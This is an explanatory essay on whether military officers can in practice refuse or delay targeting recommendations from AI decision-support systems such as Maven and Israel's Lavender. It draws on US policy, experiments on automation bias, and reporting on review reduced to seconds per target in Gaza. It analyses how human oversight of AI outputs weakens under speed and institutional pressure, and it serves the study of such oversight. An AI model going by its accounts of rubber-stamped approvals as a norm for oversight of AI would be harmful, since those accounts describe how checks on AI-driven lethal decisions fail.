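# The Practical Ability of Officers to Refuse or Delay What a Military AI Recommends

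## What an officer can do with a machine recommendation

An AI decision support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets, plans or warnings for a human to accept or reject. Armed forces want such software because their sensors collect more imagery, intercepted communications and drone video than human analysts can review. The software can use this material to propose hitting a vehicle park with a particular missile, or to warn an officer to hold fire until someone has checked the building next door. It does not release the weapon, and in the US armed forces a human officer decides whether the attack goes ahead.

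The value of an officer's decision on a machine recommendation depends on whether the officer can refuse or delay it, and on the consequences of doing so. There are roughly three views. Some people hold that officers are as free to reject a machine's proposal as a junior planner's. Others think the power to refuse is mainly formal. A third group worries more about officers rejecting advice that was better than their own judgment.

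### Decision support and the Maven Smart System

A policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describes how an officer might use a decision support system. Intelligence analysts ask it to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite pictures of concealed vehicles and social media posts from nearby civilians, then returns a ranked list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians and their property. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system matches available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. Each of these outputs is a recommendation, meaning that the machine proposes an action (strike, move) or a restraint (hold, re-check).

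The confidence level deserves some caution. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A system may forecast a missile's path well and an enemy commander's next move badly, but show the officer both in the same format.

The main US system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have computers search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew under pressure from its employees and the software firm Palantir took over. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East), Maven's three core functions are now generating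 targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage after a strike.

Image-recognition models detect objects in satellite and drone pictures. Maven cross-references the detections with military databases and open sources, adds radar signals and electronic communications, and shows the result on a single display. It then identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that one tool had replaced "eight or nine systems" and that a commander could now pick a target and a strike package by clicking on a screen. Stanley was praising a product at its maker's event, but other reports broadly agree with his description. After an attack,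 Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Palantir connected Anthropic's Claude to Maven in late 2024, and accounts differ on what the model did there. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes Claude as an interface that helped the other modules work together and did not itself recommend targets. Klare says the combined system generated target lists and ranked them by strategic importance. Both accounts can be true, and the difference matters little to the officer who receives the recommendation, because he or she sees one finished proposal whichever component produced it. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI.

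Maven is no longer an experiment. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding, and in the campaign against Iran that began on February 28 US forces used it while striking more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. By October, as a notice carried by Soldier Systems (2026) shows, the program had the support of a new Department of War Super Intelligence Office. (The Department of War is the current administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

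### From nomination to strike

Joshi's outline of US targeting, as Defense One reports it, has six steps. Machine output can now enter at nearly all of them.

1. A commander asks for options in a given scenario.
2. The intelligence directorate nominates. It builds a database of possible targets, which can run to thousands, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. Maven's target generation enters here.
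3. A specialist called a weaponeer matches each target with an available munition, a pairing that Maven also proposes.
4. A military lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of the various strikes would be. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's scenario, the estimate of civilian harm in front of the lawyer comes from the machine.
5. The strategy and plans directorate turns the database into a war plan, and may draw on courses of action that the software has generated.
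6. The operations staff issue air tasking orders, and flying units carry them out.

Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets. The approver is the officer who must consent before anyone carries out a recommended action, usually a commander or someone with authority delegated by a commander. An analyst can stop a strike earlier by leaving an entry off the list, and a lawyer can advise that an attack would be unlawful, but the commander makes the decision. The legal test for that decision is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available.

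Vetting, the check that a target is what the database says it is, mostly happens before the approver sees the target. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once been part of the military base next door, until a fence separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and Central Command apparently failed to catch the mistake. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause. Either way, an approver has little reason to object when a building is marked as military and nothing on the screen contradicts the label.

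The six steps describe a campaign that staffs prepare in advance, but fighting also produces targets that can be struck only for a short time. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's scenario, new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks the system for options using only assets already overhead. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and the lawyer must then weigh, in less time, the chance of losing the target against a greater risk to civilians.

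### Four ways to decline

An officer can approve or decline a system's recommendation, such as a strike on vehicles parked under netting beside an apartment block. Declining here means refusing the recommendation, delaying it, changing it or sending it up to a superior.

The approver can refuse the recommendation and take the vehicles off the list, for example because an analyst recognises them as farm machinery. The approver can also delay the strike for twenty minutes until a drone has passed over, or change the proposal so that the same vehicles are struck with a smaller munition after dark. If the estimate of civilian deaths is higher than the approver has authority to accept, the approver can send the proposal to a higher headquarters.

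In practice these options overlap. A delay becomes a refusal if the vehicles drive away. Sending a case to a superior also takes time, though it moves the decision, and some of the responsibility, to somebody else. Changing a proposal is less mild than it looks, because it produces a new recommendation that someone has to check, as with the larger blast radius in the memo's scenario.

All of those examples concern recommendations to act. A system can also recommend restraint, in which case refusing means using force. An officer who rejects a correct recommendation to strike lets an enemy escape who may soon kill someone. If the recommendation was wrong, the officer has prevented a disaster that perhaps nobody will ever know about. When an officer rejects a sound warning to hold fire, there will be casualties and probably a record that the warning appeared on the screen. People who speak of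 "overriding the machine" often don't say whether the machine recommended force or restraint.

A case that involved no AI suggests how useful a machine's recommendation to hold fire could be. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported movement, the machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. All the available sources had agreed, but they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos opposes handing lethal decisions to machines, but accepts that a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. That is one officer's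 judgment in hindsight, and no one can test it. The case does show that a machine's warning may reach an officer when everyone around him is urging the opposite, and that he could easily dismiss it.

### Formal and practical veto

A formal veto is the official authority to decline a recommendation. Anyone whose consent an action requires has one. An officer has a practical veto if they also have the time, information and standing to use that authority, and can bear the personal consequences of using it. Any one of these four conditions can be missing even when the other three are met.

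To be able to refuse or delay a machine's recommendation in practice, an officer needs enough time to examine the evidence and act on a doubt before the opportunity or the threat has passed. The officer also needs information besides the machine's own conclusion, such as the source image and its date, or a report from someone on the ground. The officer's objection must carry weight, which depends on rank and role. A major in an operations centre may be entitled to stop a strike that a general plainly wants, and still find it very hard to do. Finally, the personal consequences, including blame, legal exposure and damage to a career, have to be limited enough that a conscientious officer of ordinary courage would accept them. Some personal risk is acceptable, because command always involves it.

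An officer needs both time and information to review a recommendation. A full set of source images is of little use to someone who has forty seconds to look at them, and even an hour helps little if the officer can see only a confidence score.

Counting refusals does not show whether officers can refuse in practice. A headquarters that approves 99 of every 100 recommendations may have staff who are too intimidated to refuse, or it may have an accurate system and staff who checked each case and agreed. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how often the recommendations were right and what happened when they were wrong.

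Psychologists study two errors in this area, and identifying either one also requires a measure of accuracy. Automation bias is following machine advice more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. Suppose a system identifies vehicles correctly nineteen times in twenty and an experienced analyst does so seventeen times. An analyst who habitually overrules the system will make the targeting worse, but would be right to overrule it when a patrol radios in information the system has not received. Writers on military AI sometimes use "automation bias" more loosely. Klare, for instance, applies it to increased reliance on targeting systems as such, although heavy reliance is not a bias when a system is accurate enough to justify it.

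Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect operators to over-trust a system most when it combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation and the pace is fast. They add that operators are more willing to accept an output that matches what they already expected. An officer who already holds a mistaken belief may therefore approve a bad recommendation that matches it, without deferring to the machine.

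### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, is the policy usually cited for human control. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This duty falls primarily on the people who design and buy weapons. Those who authorise or operate them have a separate duty to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

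"Appropriate" deliberately has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government white paper that called it "a flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every case. The directive is more specific about controls, requiring that trained operators can readily understand the interface, get clear feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Those rules affect the information an officer has, but the directive sets no minimum time for review and includes no protection for an officer who declines a recommendation.

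The directive also probably does not cover decision support. It covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that this leaves out software which analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that one named person answers for each engagement involving such software and operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reaches a similar conclusion by examining the definition of an autonomous weapon. It notes that software as well as drones could meet the test of whether a system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", but finds that in practice the category still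 means the drone or the munition. It proposes adding software to the definition. The proposed wording keeps the phrase about acting without further intervention, however, so a program that only makes recommendations and then waits for approval could still fall outside it.

Some rules do apply to decision support. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care in using AI capabilities and to remain responsible for them. The principles do not specify what an officer must have to meet that responsibility.

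On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. One stated aim is that the AI systems the armed forces adopt should leave the chain of command and commanders' authority over operations intact. In early September, the Washington Examiner commentary *Trump's AI mandate* noted that the deadline was about to pass. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. The department may have finished one without releasing it, but outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 version.

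Congress may settle part of the question. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill for 2027 that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and apply it to military AI as well as autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require means for operators to intervene or terminate, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The draft is not law, and it is unclear how far "military AI" would cover a system that only advises. If the record-keeping rule applied to Maven, it would preserve evidence of what the system had recommended and why, which might or might not later help an officer who had declined the recommendation.

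## The case that officers can and do say no

US commanders maintain that officers can already refuse or delay what an AI recommends. On March 11, 2026, less than two weeks into the campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he added that humans also decide what not to shoot, and when. At a Pentagon briefing on April 16, he said that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief told a House subcommittee much the same in May. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven's engineers had studied how people in the field work and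 built tools that "amplify human judgment".

### Authority and judgment

People who hold this view start from the chain of command, in which a named commander has the authority to order a strike and answers for it afterwards. Commanders have always told human planners to rethink their proposals, and they can do the same with a program, which has no rank and cannot give an order. The law of war also does not require anyone to attack every lawful target, so a commander who decides not to attack one usually has not broken a rule.

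Retired commanders interviewed for Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* described the software as an aid to analysis. David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the coalition air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the "kill chain" (the process of finding and striking targets) from AI that controls it. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts to go through it. If software can analyze that information, the commander has more evidence to challenge a bad proposal.

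Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that machines can replace human decision-makers where problems are well defined and data plentiful, conditions that are rare in war. Better predictions should therefore increase the need for people who can decide what data to collect and what to do with the results. Some senior officers are openly wary of the tools. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, though he could also imagine a future in which AI determines the targets (Associated Press, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, 2026).

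Critics accept that humans give the approval but doubt that it is much of a safeguard. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) writes that putting a human in the loop "is not a solution" because people defer to machines and confusing interfaces mislead them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar argument.

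The official statements establish that officers have a formal veto, but they do not settle this dispute because none of them says how many recommendations officers declined. Stanley's testimony includes figures for targets struck and time saved (targeting timelines cut from days to seconds), but not for refusals. Deptula's standard is whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment", which only evidence about their behaviour can show. For now, the best public evidence comes from experiments.

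### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey, half of them in twelve minutes or less. They received bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total for finishing it, whatever their answers.

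The cadets had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then did ten scored rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In the five harder rounds, the picture hid one of the three features, so some aircraft were impossible to identify with certainty.

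After committing to an answer, a cadet usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The cadet read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing was still going on. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. The cadet could then keep the first answer or switch. In about one round in nine, the cadet got no advice and could not switch.

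For comparison, Kahn and colleagues took 702 respondents from an earlier survey of the general public, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table shows the main results for the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
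| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The researchers call the third row automation bias and the fourth algorithm aversion. The cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the public, but the two groups did not differ significantly in algorithm aversion.

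Cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser was well tested (8.5% of the time across all rounds) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). Neither distinction had a significant effect among the matched public. The cadets' behavior is close to what the commanders' view predicts, since the cadets considered how well the adviser had been tested and didn't defer to AI as such.

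The advice was right or wrong at random, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. The cadets behaved sensibly given what they knew, but a single sentence about testing nearly doubled their willingness to change an answer. An officer who hears that a targeting system has passed its trials gets much the same kind of assurance.

### What the percentages measure

The 3.9% figure is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct, so it understates the chance that a cadet will accept a bad recommendation. The last row of the table comes from a statistical model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, attitudes to AI, background in AI, age and sex. In that model, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve. This is still less often than the public did, but about twice the 3.9%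 figure.

The 44.4% is harder to interpret because the researchers counted correct advice as rejected whenever a cadet did not switch. A cadet who had identified the aircraft correctly and then saw the AI agree had no reason to switch, but was still counted. If the advice was correct in about half of the 516 rounds, or roughly 258, the 229 "rejections" would be nearly nine in ten of those. For all of them to be real disagreements, the cadets would have had to get nearly nine aircraft in ten wrong at first sight, though they had scored 77% in practice. Most of the 229 probably came from cadets who had been right from the start. The similarity between 44.4% and 45.1% is therefore weak evidence of how cadets treat correct advice that contradicts them.

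The wrong-advice figures have the same problem, but there it probably makes the cadets' advantage look smaller than it would if only disagreements were counted. Participants who first chose the wrong answer and then got the same answer from the AI also had no reason to switch. That must have happened more often among the public, who scored about as well in practice as they would have by tossing a coin.

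Even in a real disagreement, the cadet may have kept the first answer out of confidence about the wing shape rather than distrust of the machine. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot fully separate the two explanations, but the survey from which they drew their public sample gives a reason to think self-confidence matters. In that survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

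In that study's better-known finding, the estimated chance of switching answers on AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Switching is only a rough measure of over-reliance, because it includes people who dropped a wrong answer for a right one. Still, the pattern gave reason to expect good judgment from cadets, who scored much higher than the matched public on an index of AI background.

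It is less clear that the cadets' training made the difference. Defense One (2026) reported the West Point result as reassuring news that cadets "can be trained" to be more appropriately sceptical. But the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot definitively prove the effect of training. In their model, background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Unlike the public, the cadets had also chosen a military career, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The researchers argue that the gap matters little because identifying an aircraft from its wings requires no knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for the identification itself, but attitudes to AI advice may well have changed in those three years.

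Despite these limitations, the experiment is decent evidence that young people heading for a military career do not automatically accept a machine's recommendations. Its lead author had not been inclined to play down the danger, having already co-written *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which warned that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system.

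### From a survey to a headquarters

Unlike an approver in a headquarters, the cadets at their laptops faced no consequences for refusing the advice. If they were wrong, no real enemy aircraft got through, and nobody asked them to explain themselves. Officers may or may not get more blame for declining a recommendation than for following one, but the cadets had no reason to think about that.

The cadets also had no superior watching, let alone a general who plainly wanted the strike. They knew nothing about the adviser's past performance beyond the sentence on testing. Someone who has used a system for months will remember how often it was right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, but their own experiment gave participants no history with the system.

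The order of events may also matter. Cadets answered before they saw any advice, so they had a judgment to defend, whereas an officer using a system like Maven often sees the machine's proposal first. The task also resembles the work of a fairly junior operator, as Horowitz and Kahn said of their own study. It doesn't involve weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which makes up much of a commander's decision.

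Kahn and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. They call for similar experiments with sergeants, other services, and mid- and late-career officers. They also accept that a command could instruct its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. The limitations they discuss do not include the three that matter most for the claim that commanders can refuse, which are the lack of any personal consequences, the absence of a superior and the missing track record.

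An Israeli study comes closer to real targeting. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes research he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a detailed replica of a real decision support system. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias.

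This study is better evidence than the aircraft task because the participants were military personnel deciding whether to strike. It supports the view that soldiers do not approve whatever a targeting system proposes. Whether their extra reluctance was wise depends on how good the system's information was. The strikes were also imaginary, and Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

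A more decisive experiment would put serving commanders and their staffs through an exercise lasting several days, using a replica system with planted errors that recommended both striking and holding fire. Some teams would first see the system perform well for a long stretch. In some sessions a senior officer would make clear that he wanted the strike, and in some, officers who declined a recommendation would have to justify the decision in writing to whoever assesses their performance. In half the cases, the organisers would ask each approver for an independent judgment, and how confident he or she was in it, before showing the recommendation. They could then compare how often officers declined good and bad recommendations as refusing became harder.

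## The case that the veto exists mainly on paper

The West Point cadets could reject the machine's advice without consequences for themselves. Scholars who think an officer's veto is mostly formal argue that a working headquarters is very different, because each proposal has many more waiting behind it and approving one takes less effort and explanation than refusing it. Under those conditions, they say, officers end up confirming the system's proposals rather than reviewing them.

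### How review turns into confirmation

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, make the argument in terms of agency, meaning the capacity to understand a situation, deliberate and act in a way that keeps somebody responsible. A system that shows an officer one option, or a short list, makes it harder to choose anything else, and speed leaves the officer less time to think of alternatives. They also cite the legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on "action bias", a tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. If Bo and Dorsey are right, an officer looking at a proposed strike already leans towards approving it, whether a person or a machine proposed it.

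The way headquarters measure work can also discourage officers from refusing. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote a source familiar with Gospel, an Israeli system that suggests buildings to strike, who said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". They also quote a senior US targeting expert who told Bloomberg that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 without it, or one every two minutes. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Neither account shows that the approvals were wrong.

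An officer may also have a doubt but nothing to support it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, points out that users often cannot tell how a system reached its output because of the model itself, official secrecy, missing documentation or poor training. An officer who can say only that a strike looks wrong has a weak answer for a general who asks why it has not gone ahead. The underlying data can also be out of date, as it probably was before the Minab school strike. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, worries that judgment becomes "procedural", a step that officers complete without really reflecting.

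An officer who approves a recommendation can cite the machine's output as the reason, but one who refuses has to supply a different reason. Some civilian agencies have made this imbalance official by requiring an override justification, which means staff must give reasons or get a superior's approval before departing from a recommendation. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced this requirement for staff who use an algorithm when deciding which reports of child neglect to investigate. There is little public evidence that armed forces have a similar written rule, and the argument about military officers rests more on informal demands to explain a delay.

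### Green's critique of human oversight

The Allegheny example comes from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), which makes the argument in its most general form. Green read 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe.

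Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges erred in the other direction, frequently overriding an algorithm's advice to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Showing people an explanation of the algorithm's output could increase their trust in it even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. Green found a counterexample in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

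Green's second complaint is that requiring human review lets the people who choose a flawed system blame the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use it bore more responsibility than its operators. A military approver who signs for a target without any means of checking it could be blamed in much the same way.

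If people tend to override the wrong cases, as Green's critique suggests, making the veto easier will produce more refusals but not better targeting. He would instead require agencies to show in writing, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that case for public approval. However, his evidence comes largely from courts, police and laboratory studies, and the experiments on cadets and Israeli military personnel gave a more favourable picture of how soldiers treat a machine's advice.

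### The triage trap

An AI may narrow an officer's choices before the officer has a recommendation to refuse. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a targeting screen full of structures and heat signatures, with aircraft overhead that have only minutes of fuel left. The AI highlights one building, and the commander focuses on it. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the other targets, so the commander can only approve or reject the one that is left.

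Talbert saw something similar in a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was watching hotel surveillance feeds when a man they were tracking left by a side exit with his head lowered, in a simple disguise. The software ranked that feed below others with more confident matches. Another sensor later suggested that he had left, and an analyst who rewound the footage recognised him by his uneven walk. A veto would not have helped, because the system had never put the right image forward for anyone to accept or reject.

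Human staffs also narrow the options before a commander sees them, and Talbert accepts that AI speeds up pressures that existed long before it. But a commander can ask a staff officer what was left out and why, and can get that information from software only if its designers built in a way to provide it. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to state when a system must show rival hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. He would also hide the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment, and require the decision-maker to give a one-sentence reason before authorising a strike. This last proposal would shift the burden of explanation, which usually falls on the officer who refuses, to the one who approves. Talbert argues from experience and gives no data on how often the trap occurs. He concedes that people under pressure will find workarounds or treat the required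 reason as a formality.

### Lavender and the dispute over Gaza

The most detailed public account of review as a formality comes from Gaza. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. They described a system, also called Lavender, that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

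According to these officers, Lavender was at first only an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. From then on, the sources said, officers were to treat Lavender's selection of a person like an order, and did not need to ask the reason for it or look at the raw intelligence. For junior suspects, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. reported spending 20 seconds on each name and getting through dozens a day. An assessment of the expected harm to bystanders still followed.

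That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who had been given a militant's old phone, an error B. called common. If the 90% figure held across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. That figure may well not have held, because B. said that the army attacked people with lower scores when targets ran short, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative sometimes brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

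The 20-second figure has been applied more broadly than the evidence supports. In the English text of Abraham's report, one source says he or she personally spent 20 seconds on each target. Human Rights Watch, citing the same investigation, writes that "intelligence officers" reportedly spent about that long on each nomination. Abraham does attribute to his sources generally the claim that staff checked only the target's sex.

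The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account, telling *The Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people cleared for attack. It published a fuller reply in June 2024, which it last updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024). Under the procedures it describes, neither Lavender nor Gospel can be the sole basis for a target. An analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment of the likely civilian harm.

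If those procedures were followed, a name from Lavender could not have had the force of an order. But the IDF was describing what its rules require, while the officers were describing what they did in the first weeks of the war. The IDF did not say in either statement how long reviews took or how many names analysts rejected. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts "at least partially consonant" and identifies the real disagreement as what happened after the machine's initial screening.

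Later reporting has not settled whether reviews took only seconds. No independent investigation appears to have refuted that account, and the main denial still comes from the IDF itself. A *Washington Post* investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, reported a debate inside the Israeli military over whether the AI's output received enough scrutiny. Three people familiar with the systems told the *Post*, according to The Jerusalem Post, that Lavender scored people on their likelihood of being militants. That is hard to reconcile with the description of Lavender as "simply a database", but it does not show how long anyone spent reviewing a name.

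Outsiders cannot check either version. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the systems cannot be judged without full access to them. Sylvia (2025) found that the IDF had still not granted that access. It therefore remains unknown how many strikes followed a review of a few seconds, how long the practice lasted, how many mistakes the later stages caught, how often anyone turned down a name, and what happened to those who did.

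Even if the six officers are right, Lavender is an odd example of a veto that officers were afraid to use, because they say the army had decided that checking junior suspects was not worth the time. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong it was "because human beings have the wrong rules". +972 Magazine, which is far more critical of the campaign, titled a follow-up article *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*.

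### Bias and incentive

Critics often merge two explanations of why officers approve what the machine recommends. Officers may trust it more than they should and so not want to refuse, or they may have doubts but approve anyway because the downsides of refusing are too great. Human Rights Watch comes close to merging these explanations when it applies the term "automation bias" to users who lack the time or information to judge for themselves. Officers without enough time may have good judgment but be unable to use it.

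Both explanations appear in B.'s testimony. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, a judgment about reliability that may or may not have been sound. B. also recalled superiors shouting at the staff to bring more targets, which was an incentive to produce names, but did not describe anyone being punished for rejecting one.

The experiments on cadets and Israeli personnel count against a strong version of the first explanation, but they did not test the second.

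If the trouble is bias, officers need practice on cases where the machine is wrong, and a procedure that makes them commit to a view before they see its answer. Green cites evidence that such a procedure can help. Neither measure does much about incentives. An analyst who correctly writes down "farm machinery" but lets the strike go through because the general is waiting needs a commander who does not rate staff by the number of targets they produce, and some protection if a reasonable refusal turns out badly. That protection would not help a colleague who sees no reason to refuse. Talbert expects his own proposals to fail wherever the institution punishes hesitation.

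A headquarters could find out which problem it has by asking officers to record a confidential judgment alongside each official decision. If an officer approved a bad recommendation and privately agreed with it, the officer's judgment or information was at fault. If the officer privately disagreed, something deterred the officer from refusing.

### What a low refusal rate can show

The refusal rate alone cannot show whether officers rarely refuse because the recommendations are good, as defenders of these systems can argue. Together with an error rate, though, it limits how many of the errors officers could have caught. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, the proportion in the Lavender sample. If officers refuse ten, at least 90 wrong recommendations have gone through. If only ten of the 1,000 are wrong, the same ten refusals could have caught every error.

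Frequent refusals are also weak evidence that the veto works. European and British data protection guidance treats near-constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green objects that routine disagreement is no safeguard when people override the algorithm in the wrong cases, as the American judges did.

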